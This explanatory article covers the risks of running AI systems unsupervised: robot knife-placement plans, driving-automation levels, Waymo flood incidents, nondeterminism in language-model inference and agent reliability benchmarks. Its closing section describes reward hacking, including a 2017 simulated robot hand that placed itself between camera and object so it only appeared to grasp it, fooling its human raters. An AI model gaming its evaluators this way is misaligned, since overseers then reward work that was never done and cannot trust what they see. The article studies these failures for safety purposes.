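# Leaving AI systems unsupervised around people: why their outputs can be unexpected and how people get hurt

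## What it means to leave an AI system unsupervised near people

An AI system runs unsupervised when nobody can notice a bad output and stop it before it takes effect. Driverless taxis and consumer chatbots already run this way. (The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", a way of training models.) The operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys the system and is responsible for it, decides whether to run it unsupervised.

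A household robot might be told, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby," and put the knife on a table. It has completed the task, but the child can now reach the knife. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives this hypothetical example when presenting a benchmark of robot plans, alongside a safer plan that ends with the knife in a closed drawer. A filter that looked only for harmful instructions would rightly let this one through, because the instruction is harmless. Putting the knife on the table is dangerous only because a child is near the table. A parent in the room would have seen that and moved the knife.

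### What counts as an output

An output is whatever the system produces that a person or a machine then acts on. A chatbot outputs sentences. An agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using software tools, outputs software actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or placing an order. A robot or a driverless car outputs movements. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) similarly distinguishes three ways an AI system affects the world: through people who read its output and then make decisions, through information systems, or directly through machinery.

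They also point out that one output can take effect in several places. In a chemical plant, an output is first a signal inside a computer, then a current from a controller, then an opening valve, then a flow of liquid and a reaction downstream. Similarly, the kitchen robot's output is first a line in a plan, then a movement of the arm, and finally a knife within a child's reach. Somebody who reads the plan can stop the robot before its arm moves, which is the first sign of danger that somebody in the kitchen would see.

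### Why the operator cannot read the behaviour off the code

An engineer who writes a heating controller types a rule such as "below 19 degrees, switch the boiler on", and anyone who can read the code knows what the controller will do at 18 degrees. The developers of a trained model instead write a procedure that runs the model on many examples and gradually adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come closer to the ones they want. The result is a file of numbers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one of the language models that Zhang and colleagues tried as a robot planner (the software that turns an instruction into a sequence of actions), has 671 billion of them. No line in that file deals with knives or children. Even an operator who has the whole file must run the model to find out what it does, and many operators only rent access and never see the file.

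Operators can't learn everything a trained model will do by running it. Engineers could test many older automated systems exhaustively, or prove mathematically that they stay within bounds. A trained model presents too many possibilities to try, as Arnold and Toner (2021) explain in *AI Accidents*, so companies check a sample of its decisions by hand. A sample can show that the model behaves acceptably on average, but it gives little confidence about extreme cases, and a serious injury is usually an extreme case. Researchers have learned to trace more of what happens inside these models since 2021, but no method yet gives an operator a reliable list of what a model will do.

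### Degrees of supervision

A supervisor is a person who watches the system while it runs and can correct or stop it. In the strictest arrangement, often called "human in the loop", nothing takes effect until a person approves it. For example, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can propose a command and wait for the user to accept it before running it.

With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving works this way in customers' cars, where the driver must supervise. According to Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany*, Mercedes-Benz plans a comparable system for Germany in the first half of 2027, and the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible for the car.

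Remote assistance is a looser form of supervision, in which a distant person answers the system's requests for help but does not watch it continuously. The term entered the standard vocabulary of driving automation in 2021, and SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists it among the more important changes in that year's revision. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has staff who answer questions from its cars. This help does not reach problems that a car's software fails to detect, because the car then sends no request.

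In the most extreme case, nobody supervises the system. When someone writes to a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, no employee reads the reply before it arrives. The user reads it, but she is the person it might hurt, and she may have asked because she could not judge the answer herself.

One company can run several of these arrangements at once. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, which relays the trade site Electrek, Tesla's customers must supervise their cars, its robotaxis carry passengers without a supervising driver in limited zones of several cities, and in the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules require a safety driver in every vehicle. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which arrangement is in force. Tesla removed the safety operators from its Austin robotaxis in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi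 service in San Antonio*. Yet in August, Bonk (2026) wrote only that the fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. When Tesla announced its San Antonio service, it did not specify whether safety operators would ride in the cars. Readers therefore need a date, a place and a number of vehicles to judge a claim that a fleet is "unsupervised".

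### The driving levels

Carmakers and regulators describe supervision on the road with a scale from 0 to 5, which comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 2 to 4 matter most here. A chart from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, describes them by who drives and who monitors:

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed continuously, but the human is still the driver and must monitor the road.
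- At Level 3 the system does all the driving, and the human must be available to take over when it can no longer operate.
- At Level 4 the system does all the driving within limited service areas, and needs no human driver there.

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the scale, states the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The guide also distinguishes between needing a driver to take over for safety when prompted and needing one to reach the destination. A Level 3 feature may need a driver for safety, while a Level 4 feature may need one only to finish the trip, because it has to be able to reach a safe stop by itself.

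Levels apply to individual features, not whole cars, and a feature above Level 2 is approved only for certain places, weather, users and tasks. Vehicle engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain". They can be narrow. The American version of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature, worked only on approved freeways, in daylight and suitable weather, at up to 40 miles an hour. The company has left it out of the updated S-Class. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company's technology chief conceded the feature came too early and offered customers too little within those limits. Its Level 2 replacement handles city junctions and traffic lights, but the driver can never look away. NHTSA states that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

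Waymo's taxis are the main Level 4 example. They operate in 15 American cities and have covered 271.3 million miles with passengers and nobody behind the wheel, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls robotaxis from US highways*. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026. The range of conditions in which a system operates can also shrink. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways across the country but continued on city streets. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from its cars entering closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

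### Expected harm

A hazard is a possible source of injury, such as a knife within a child's reach. Harm is the injury itself, such as a cut. Exposure is the number of hours, miles or conversations over which people could be harmed, such as the hours the robot and child spend together in the kitchen. Risk combines how likely the injury is with how bad it would be. The robot in the example created a hazard, and whether harm follows depends on what the child does next and whether an adult comes in.

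The three quantities that an operator has to estimate fit into one line:

**expected harm = rate × exposure × severity**

The rate is the number of injuries per hour, the exposure is the number of hours, and the severity is the average damage per injury. As an invented example, suppose the robot leaves a knife within reach once in every 1,000 hours, and one such knife in 50 cuts a child if nobody moves it, which makes one cut per 50,000 hours. A family that runs the robot for two hours a day reaches 730 hours a year and would wait about 68 years, on average, for a cut, so it would probably think the robot is safe. Five hundred such families reach 365,000 hours a year and can expect 7.3 cuts. If the average cut keeps a child from using a hand normally for three days, the expected harm across those families is about 22 days of lost use a year.

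If a parent in every kitchen moves nine in ten knives before a child finds them, the expected number of cuts drops to 0.73. Similarly, a supervisor who catches a share *c* of an AI system's bad outputs multiplies the expected harm by 1 − *c*, provided the outputs caught are as dangerous as those missed. Removing the supervisor multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − *c*), which is 10 if *c* is 0.9 but only 1.25 if *c* is 0.2. Supervisors often miss bad outputs, so an operator should measure *c* before relying on a supervisor.

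The formula gives an average, which can mislead because all 500 robots run the same model and share its flaws. Arnold and Toner make this point about a fleet of cars with one image-recognition algorithm, where a single flaw could make any of them crash. The robots might cause no cuts for several years and then dozens in the week after a software update, even if the average is 7.3 a year. An operator also can't tell from an average severity of three days whether a death is possible. To estimate the worst case, Williams and Yampolskiy suggest imagining that a hostile person controls the system and asking how much damage they could do. Accidents will almost always do less. For a robot that handles knives around children, the worst case is a death, and the operator should know that before looking at any average.

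### When a missing supervisor matters most

How much the lack of supervision matters depends on four things: how fast the harm happens, whether anyone can undo it, whether the people affected agreed to the risk, and whether they can get out of the way. Speed and escape affect the rate in the formula, and reversibility affects the severity. The formula doesn't include consent, so an operator who looks only at expected harm will overlook it.

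Williams and Yampolskiy name four conditions for a timely intervention: enough delay between the output and its effect, a system whose state people can observe, people who pay attention to it, and some means of correcting the fault. The knife may lie on the table for ten minutes, and an adult who looks in during that time can put it away. But a supervisor who is watching can do almost nothing when an arm swings into someone's face, so protection against harm that fast has to come from approval before the action or from limits built into the machine. Removing the supervisor matters most when the harm is slow, because a person would have had time to act.

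Nothing reverses a death or a bad burn, whereas a shop will take back a mistaken order and a deleted file may survive in a backup. Stopping the system is not always safe. Anyone can switch off a robot vacuum cleaner in the middle of a room, but a car that stops in a freeway lane with moving traffic becomes a new hazard.

Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but pedestrians don't choose to be near one. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations, The Straits Times reports. Whatever the cause, the child had not agreed to share the street with the car. The legal scholar Lior, as retold by Williams and Yampolskiy, bases liability on this asymmetry, arguing that a defendant should be liable for an AI accident if it created a disproportionate risk compared with any risk the victim created. Lior's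 example is a child injured by a security robot in a shopping mall. Human drivers also impose risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, so a lack of consent cannot rule out every unsupervised system. But it does mean that benefits to the customer do not by themselves justify endangering a bystander.

The last feature is whether people can get away from the system. An adult can step back from a slow robot, but a toddler may not know to, and a patient in bed cannot. In San Diego, a Waymo car got stuck on active train tracks and reversed through the crossing barrier to avoid a train, according to TechRadar. The car was empty, but a passenger would have had no way to steer it.

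### The operator's questions

An operator thinking of removing the supervisor has five questions to answer in this order, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. **What might it output?** For the kitchen robot, this covers every place where the arm could leave a knife, including places that never came up in a demonstration.
2. **Who could be hurt?** The list includes visitors, bystanders and children as well as the customer.
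3. **Who could stop it?** The answer should be a particular person with enough time to act. A parent who is upstairs does not count.
4. **What limits hold without a person?** The robot might be physically unable to pick up a blade, or it might have a dependable fallback, which is what a system does when it cannot continue safely, such as stopping or handing over.
5. **What evidence is enough?** If the true rate is one cut in 50,000 hours, a month without injuries in one kitchen adds up to 60 hours and proves almost nothing.

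## Why the same request can produce different results

If the kitchen robot's planner gets the same instruction twenty times, it might send the knife to the drawer on eighteen runs and to the table on two. Engineers call this nondeterminism, which means getting different outputs from what the user sees as the same input. One good demonstration therefore shows that a system can do a task, but not that it will do it next time.

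### How a language model chooses its next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this draw "sampling".

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If T is the temperature, then

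**probability of a token = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens**

Suppose the planner has written "Move the knife to the" and only three tokens can follow: "drawer" with a score of 2, "table" with 1 and "counter" with 0. These scores are invented, but the formula turns them into the following probabilities (rounded):

| Temperature | drawer | table | counter |
|---|---|---|---|
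| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, about a quarter of the plans send the knife to the table, even though the drawer has the highest score. The formula can't divide by zero, so at a temperature of 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead. That removes the random draw, so the same text should produce the same scores, the same token and, step by step, the same answer.

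### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

In practice, the same request often produces different results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the cause through three steps.

The first step is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

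The order of the additions changes because a server handles several users' requests together, in batches of varying size. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can do a whole sum for one request. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up their partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the scores. Many engineers had instead blamed the chips, which do thousands of sums at once and might combine the results in whatever order they finish. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, every result was identical.

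Finally, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can't see or control. The server may behave the same way whenever it receives the same set of requests, but each user sends only part of that set, so repeating a request can still produce a different result.

A change in the last digits of the tokens' scores usually makes no difference, because one token scores much higher than the others. When two tokens are nearly tied, the change can affect which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the text so far, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

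Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless, unlike a swap between "drawer" and "table" in a robot's plan.

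A robot that runs the model on its own computer, one request at a time, should not be affected by other users' requests. Its outputs may still vary somewhat, because batch size is not the only thing that changes the order of the sums. Servers also split long requests into pieces of varying length and reuse stored results from earlier requests, and *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that both can change the scores.

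### What repeatable answers cost

The fix is to make the software add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. It then timed a smaller model on 1,000 short requests. The default software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved version took 42, which is about 60% longer than the default.

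Later software reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for running language models. In 50 trials of each test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced the same output every time. The deterministic mode also accepts a "seed", a number that fixes the random draws, so answers repeat even at temperatures above 0. The developers still recommended this mode mainly for debugging.

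On a shared server, making one user's answer deterministic also slows responses for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a deterministic answer forced its whole batch through the slower calculation and cut the server's output by 56%. An operator who rents access to a model should therefore not assume that temperature 0 comes with a deterministic mode.

Even software with such a mode may not give repeatable results. Qin and colleagues tested the modes in SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, with two small models. Three of the four set-ups passed every test with one model, but all four gave mismatched scores in every kind of test with the other, Gemma3-4B. These tests are stricter than most operators need, because they count a difference in the last digit of a score even if the chosen token stays the same. But the results show that operators have to check repeatability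 on the exact model and software they use.

### How consistently agents finish whole tasks

Two differently worded texts can be equally good, so operators care more about whether the whole task succeeds each time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured how consistently agents completed tasks, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds, and the team used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors.

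Each agent tried each task five times. The team set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, so most of the variation in those models' results came from causes like the batch effect. Users can't set the temperature of models that reason at length before answering, so those ran on default settings.

The team's measure of outcome consistency is a short formula. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, then

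**outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²**

and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. At an 80% success rate the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, which may look harsh for a system that is usually right. But such a system has only a 0.8⁵ = 0.33 chance of succeeding five times running. The team gives the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five, which works out at 0.04.

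An agent that always fails also scores 1 for outcome consistency, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the same team publishes its scores, the 15 agents range from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 because it failed so consistently. According to the tracker, an early version of the formula wrongly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the consistency scores in the preprint are unreliable.

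The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The order may not matter in a web search, but a child could be hurt if a robot sometimes puts down a knife before checking where the child is.

### Rewording, faults and confidence

People rarely phrase a request the same way twice. Rabanser and colleagues had another model rewrite each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. According to Princeton's tracker, the agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy on the rewritten tasks. The losses were larger on GAIA's research questions than on τ-bench's airline tasks. An airline agent has only a few possible actions, so it often takes the right one even when it misreads a request, but misreading a research question can start a completely different search.

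Some of this loss may come from the rewriting. In one sample from the paper, from a setting outside the main results, "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me---three total". The new wording omits that the bags are checked, so an agent that handled them differently would not necessarily be wrong.

The agents coped much better with technical faults. When the team made a random 20% of tool calls fail with timeouts, error messages or garbled replies, most agents kept nearly all of their accuracy. However, in the team's published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten survives all three retries, so about 2% of calls would return a lasting fault to the agent. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agent would cope with a robot's unreliable network connection.

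The team also asked each agent how confident it was after each task. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, have become better calibrated. But an agent that gave 80% confidence to every task and succeeded on 80% of them would be well calibrated, even though its confidence wouldn't help identify which tasks it had failed. The team therefore measured how often an agent gave higher confidence to a task it had passed than to one it had failed. Random guessing would score 50%. On the tracker, the best agent scores 75%, and the most accurate agent scores only 54%.

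Some operators plan to let a system run alone and have it call a person when its confidence is low. That plan depends on the system detecting its own bad outputs, which these agents did poorly. Waymo's remote support has the same weakness, because staff never hear about a problem that the car did not detect.

Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in the study, were no more reliable than their predecessors.

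Rabanser and colleagues point out several limits. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each used a single set of surrounding software, which another developer might improve on. Choosing and weighting the measures is partly subjective. Running the agents at a temperature of 0 may also make them look more consistent than they would be in products that use a higher one. None of the tasks involved a robot, so the results don't directly measure how often an arm would repeat a movement.

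### Newer models

Several teams have since run stronger models repeatedly on the same tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times. A task counted as a success only if the right records had changed and nothing else had. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran auditing tasks eight times each.

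| Test | Model | Tasks passed on an average run | Tasks passed on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 are nine points apart on an average run but 30 points apart when all 20 runs must succeed, so an operator who compared them on a single run would miss most of the difference. Some of the variation in the business tasks may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between runs, but real customers' replies vary too.

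The table also shows that a system fails more often on some tasks than on others. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing every task, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03% of them. It actually did so on 47.5%, so it must be dependable on many tasks and fail some or all of the time on others. An operator can find the dependable tasks and allow only those to run unsupervised, but a single run of each task isn't enough to identify them. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Sonnet tried 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time.

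No model is the most reliable at everything. In the auditing tests, GPT-6 Astra fell further behind Claude Opus 5.5 as the number of required successes grew. But on the coding tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, with full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on more tasks, 47 compared with 36. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but an unsupervised system acts on its first attempt.

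There is also evidence that strong models can be consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 467 tasks five times each, all requiring agents to make long chains of dependent software calls. The strongest models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when all five runs had to succeed, while the score of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, fell by 26.3. But these tasks were well within the strongest models' ability, which leaves little room for variation. The most reassuring results therefore come from easy tasks, and operators should be wary of using a system near its limits.

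Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Princeton formula gives a high score for failing consistently, while a count of perfect runs does not.

### Small failure rates over many requests

A system that rarely fails can still produce many failures if it handles enough requests. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of requests and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in 1,000 requests is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day would average ten failures a day.

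Real failures are often correlated. They can cluster after a software update, as the cuts from the 500 kitchen robots did, so a few weeks without a failure are weak evidence that it is safe to remove the supervisor.

### Why a deterministic system is not necessarily a safe one

A deterministic mode makes a system's outputs repeatable, which is useful but does not by itself make the system safe. After an accident, investigators can replay the recorded input and see the same output. Developers can confirm that a fix works, and a system that passes a test on a given input will keep passing it until somebody changes the system. Rabanser and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. They also argue that an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is easier to manage than one that succeeds at random 60% of the time,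 because users can learn which tasks to avoid giving it.

A deterministic system can repeat a bad output as reliably as a good one. If the planner's top-scoring token after "Move the knife to the" is "table", then with a temperature of 0 and a fixed order of additions, it will choose the table every time. With random sampling, it would sometimes choose the drawer instead. In a fleet of 500 deterministic robots, every household that gives the same instruction in the same situation would get the same dangerous plan.

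The guarantee also covers only identical inputs, and a machine near people almost never gets the same input twice. Two camera images of the same kitchen, taken a second apart, differ slightly in light and sensor noise. The planner receives different numbers each time, so even a perfectly deterministic model may choose differently. The same goes for words. "Put the knife down, there's a kid here" is a new input, even if the parent means exactly what she meant yesterday. An operator therefore has to test small changes as well as exact repeats. (Larger changes, where the situation differs from anything in the training or tests, are a separate problem.)

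### A repeat-run test for operators

An operator can measure most of this without access to the model's internals. They need a simulator, a robot with its arm disconnected or, for a software agent, a copy of the records that the agent can safely damage.

1. Write down exactly what is under test: the model and its version, the instructions, the tools, the temperature and the place where the model runs. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, tie every reliability claim to a specific deployment for this reason, since the same product with different tools or permissions carries a different risk.
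2. Choose about 20 requests that people will really make, and include the ones where a mistake could hurt somebody.
3. Before the first run, decide what counts as a success, what counts as a dangerous output and what minimum result is acceptable. Anyone who sets the minimum afterwards will be tempted to fit it to the results.
4. Run each request 20 times and reset everything between runs, so that one attempt can't affect the next. If the model runs on a shared server, spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, because the batch size changes with the load.
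5. Reword each request in five ways and repeat the runs. For a robot, also move the objects slightly and change the lighting. Have a person check that each new version still asks for the same thing.
6. For each request, report the success rate, the outcome consistency and whether every run succeeded. Count dangerous outputs separately, and don't let a good average make up for them. Hsu and colleagues apply the same rule: an agent that misses a safety minimum fails, however well it does on average.
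7. Repeat the test whenever the model, instructions, tools or permissions change. If a provider can update the model without notice, repeat it on a schedule as well.

Suppose the planner sends the knife to the drawer on 18 of its 20 runs. Its success rate is 90% and its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. At that rate, it has a 59% chance of sending all of the next five knives to the drawer. If the operator decided beforehand that no knife may end up within a child's reach, the planner has failed, whatever its scores.

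If twenty runs of the same request show no fault, the system may still have a rare one. Twenty runs have an 88% chance of revealing a fault that occurs on one run in ten, but only an 18% chance for one run in a hundred and 2% for one in a thousand. The test is good at finding systems that are plainly too erratic to leave unsupervised, but ruling out rare failures takes far more runs.

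## Why a system that passed its tests can behave differently in use

A system that gives the same output every time a tester repeats a request can still fail in its first week of use, because real users create situations that no tester tried. This can happen for at least six reasons, and each needs a different test.

### Situations that the tests did not cover

Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations in which developers trained and tested a system and those it meets in use. A test score is an average over the test cases, so it estimates the error rate only for a similar mix of situations:

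**error rate = sum over all situations of (share of cases × error rate in that situation)**

Suppose a driverless car makes a dangerous mistake on 0.01% of dry trips and on half of the trips that meet a flooded road. If only one test trip in 100,000 meets a flood, floods barely affect the error rate in testing, which is 0.0105%. In a storm where 2% of trips meet a flood, the same software has an error rate of about 1%, nearly a hundred times higher.

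Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio in February 2026, and in early April one of its empty cars got stranded in floodwater there, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). On 20 April another empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The filing does not give its speed. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, and nobody was hurt.

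On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. According to the filing, all of them had the defect, because the fault was in the driving software they shared. The recall did not take the cars off the road. Waymo owned them all and had already applied the interim limits to every one.

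Those limits did not prevent the next incident. On 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and stayed there for about an hour. Waymo uses National Weather Service flash flood alerts as one of the signals to prepare its fleet, but it said the roads flooded before any alert was issued (Quartz, 2026). A safeguard that depends on those alerts can't help in that situation. A journalist who rode in a Waymo that day reported that it drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

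Waymo resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September with software that it said was better at detecting floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). It opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). When NHTSA acknowledged the recall filing, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one. Neither outlet mentions such a report, so it is unconfirmed whether the recall has formally ended.

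On 18 November, central San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets. One had a passenger and sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before staff moved it remotely. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If they stopped out of caution, that was safer for their passengers than driving in, but they still blocked traffic. Five days later, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Seven months after the San Antonio flood, the company's main protection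 against severe floods was still to keep its cars off the road.

The filing leaves the cause blank, so it doesn't prove that Waymo had too few floods in its training or test data. The car also detected the water, so the mistake was in what the software did next. But floods on fast roads are rare, and a good record in ordinary driving is weak evidence of how a car will handle one.

The usual warning sign is a series of minor failures under the same condition. Government Technology reports that Waymo cars with passengers had already got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September. Neither those incidents nor the first one in San Antonio hurt anyone, so an operator who counted only injuries would have missed the pattern. Operators should sort their test cases and near misses by condition, such as heavy rain or a child in the room, and treat any condition with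 only a few cases as untested, however good the overall score is.

### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

Two models can get the same test score and still behave differently in use. Training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in a random order, so a developer who runs the same training twice gets two different models. If both do equally well on the test, the test can't show which one will behave better elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

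They illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. In the first weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − γ, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. Suppose the early case counts show a growth rate of 0.2. A β of 0.3 with a γ of 0.1 fits them, and so does a β of 0.5 with a γ of 0.3. If R stands for β ÷ γ, the standard equations give

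**share of people infected at the peak = 1 − (1 + ln R) ÷ R**

which is 30% for the first pair and 9% for the second. (These figures are invented.) More early data of the same kind would not settle which forecast to believe, because both pairs predict nearly the same early weeks.

Trained models can also score alike on a test and then behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. All 50 copies got about 76% on the usual test, but their accuracy varied far more on pixelated images. The team also trained several copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. These performed about equally well on ordinary test images, but not on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A hospital that bought one copy and used such a camera could not have told from the test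 score whether that copy would work well.

The gap between a system's test results and its later behavior can be very large. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

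Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models many times on tasks such as handling sequences longer than those in the training data. The copies tended to fall into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. Training a leading commercial model costs too much to repeat dozens of times, so the evidence for the largest models is indirect.

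For an operator, the practical danger comes with updates, because a provider may replace a model with a new version that gets the same test score but makes different mistakes. If users report unfamiliar kinds of errors while the test score stays level, underspecification is a likely cause. A simple check is to run the old and new versions on recorded inputs from real use and have a person look at the cases where they disagree. This doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance, but it will miss any mistake that both versions make.

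### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Developers train many systems by scoring their attempts and reinforcing whatever scored well. The score only approximates what the developer wants, and a system sometimes learns to raise the score without doing the job, which researchers call "reward hacking".

In an early example from 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people to compare short video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because the people comparing the clips could see only one angle, they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

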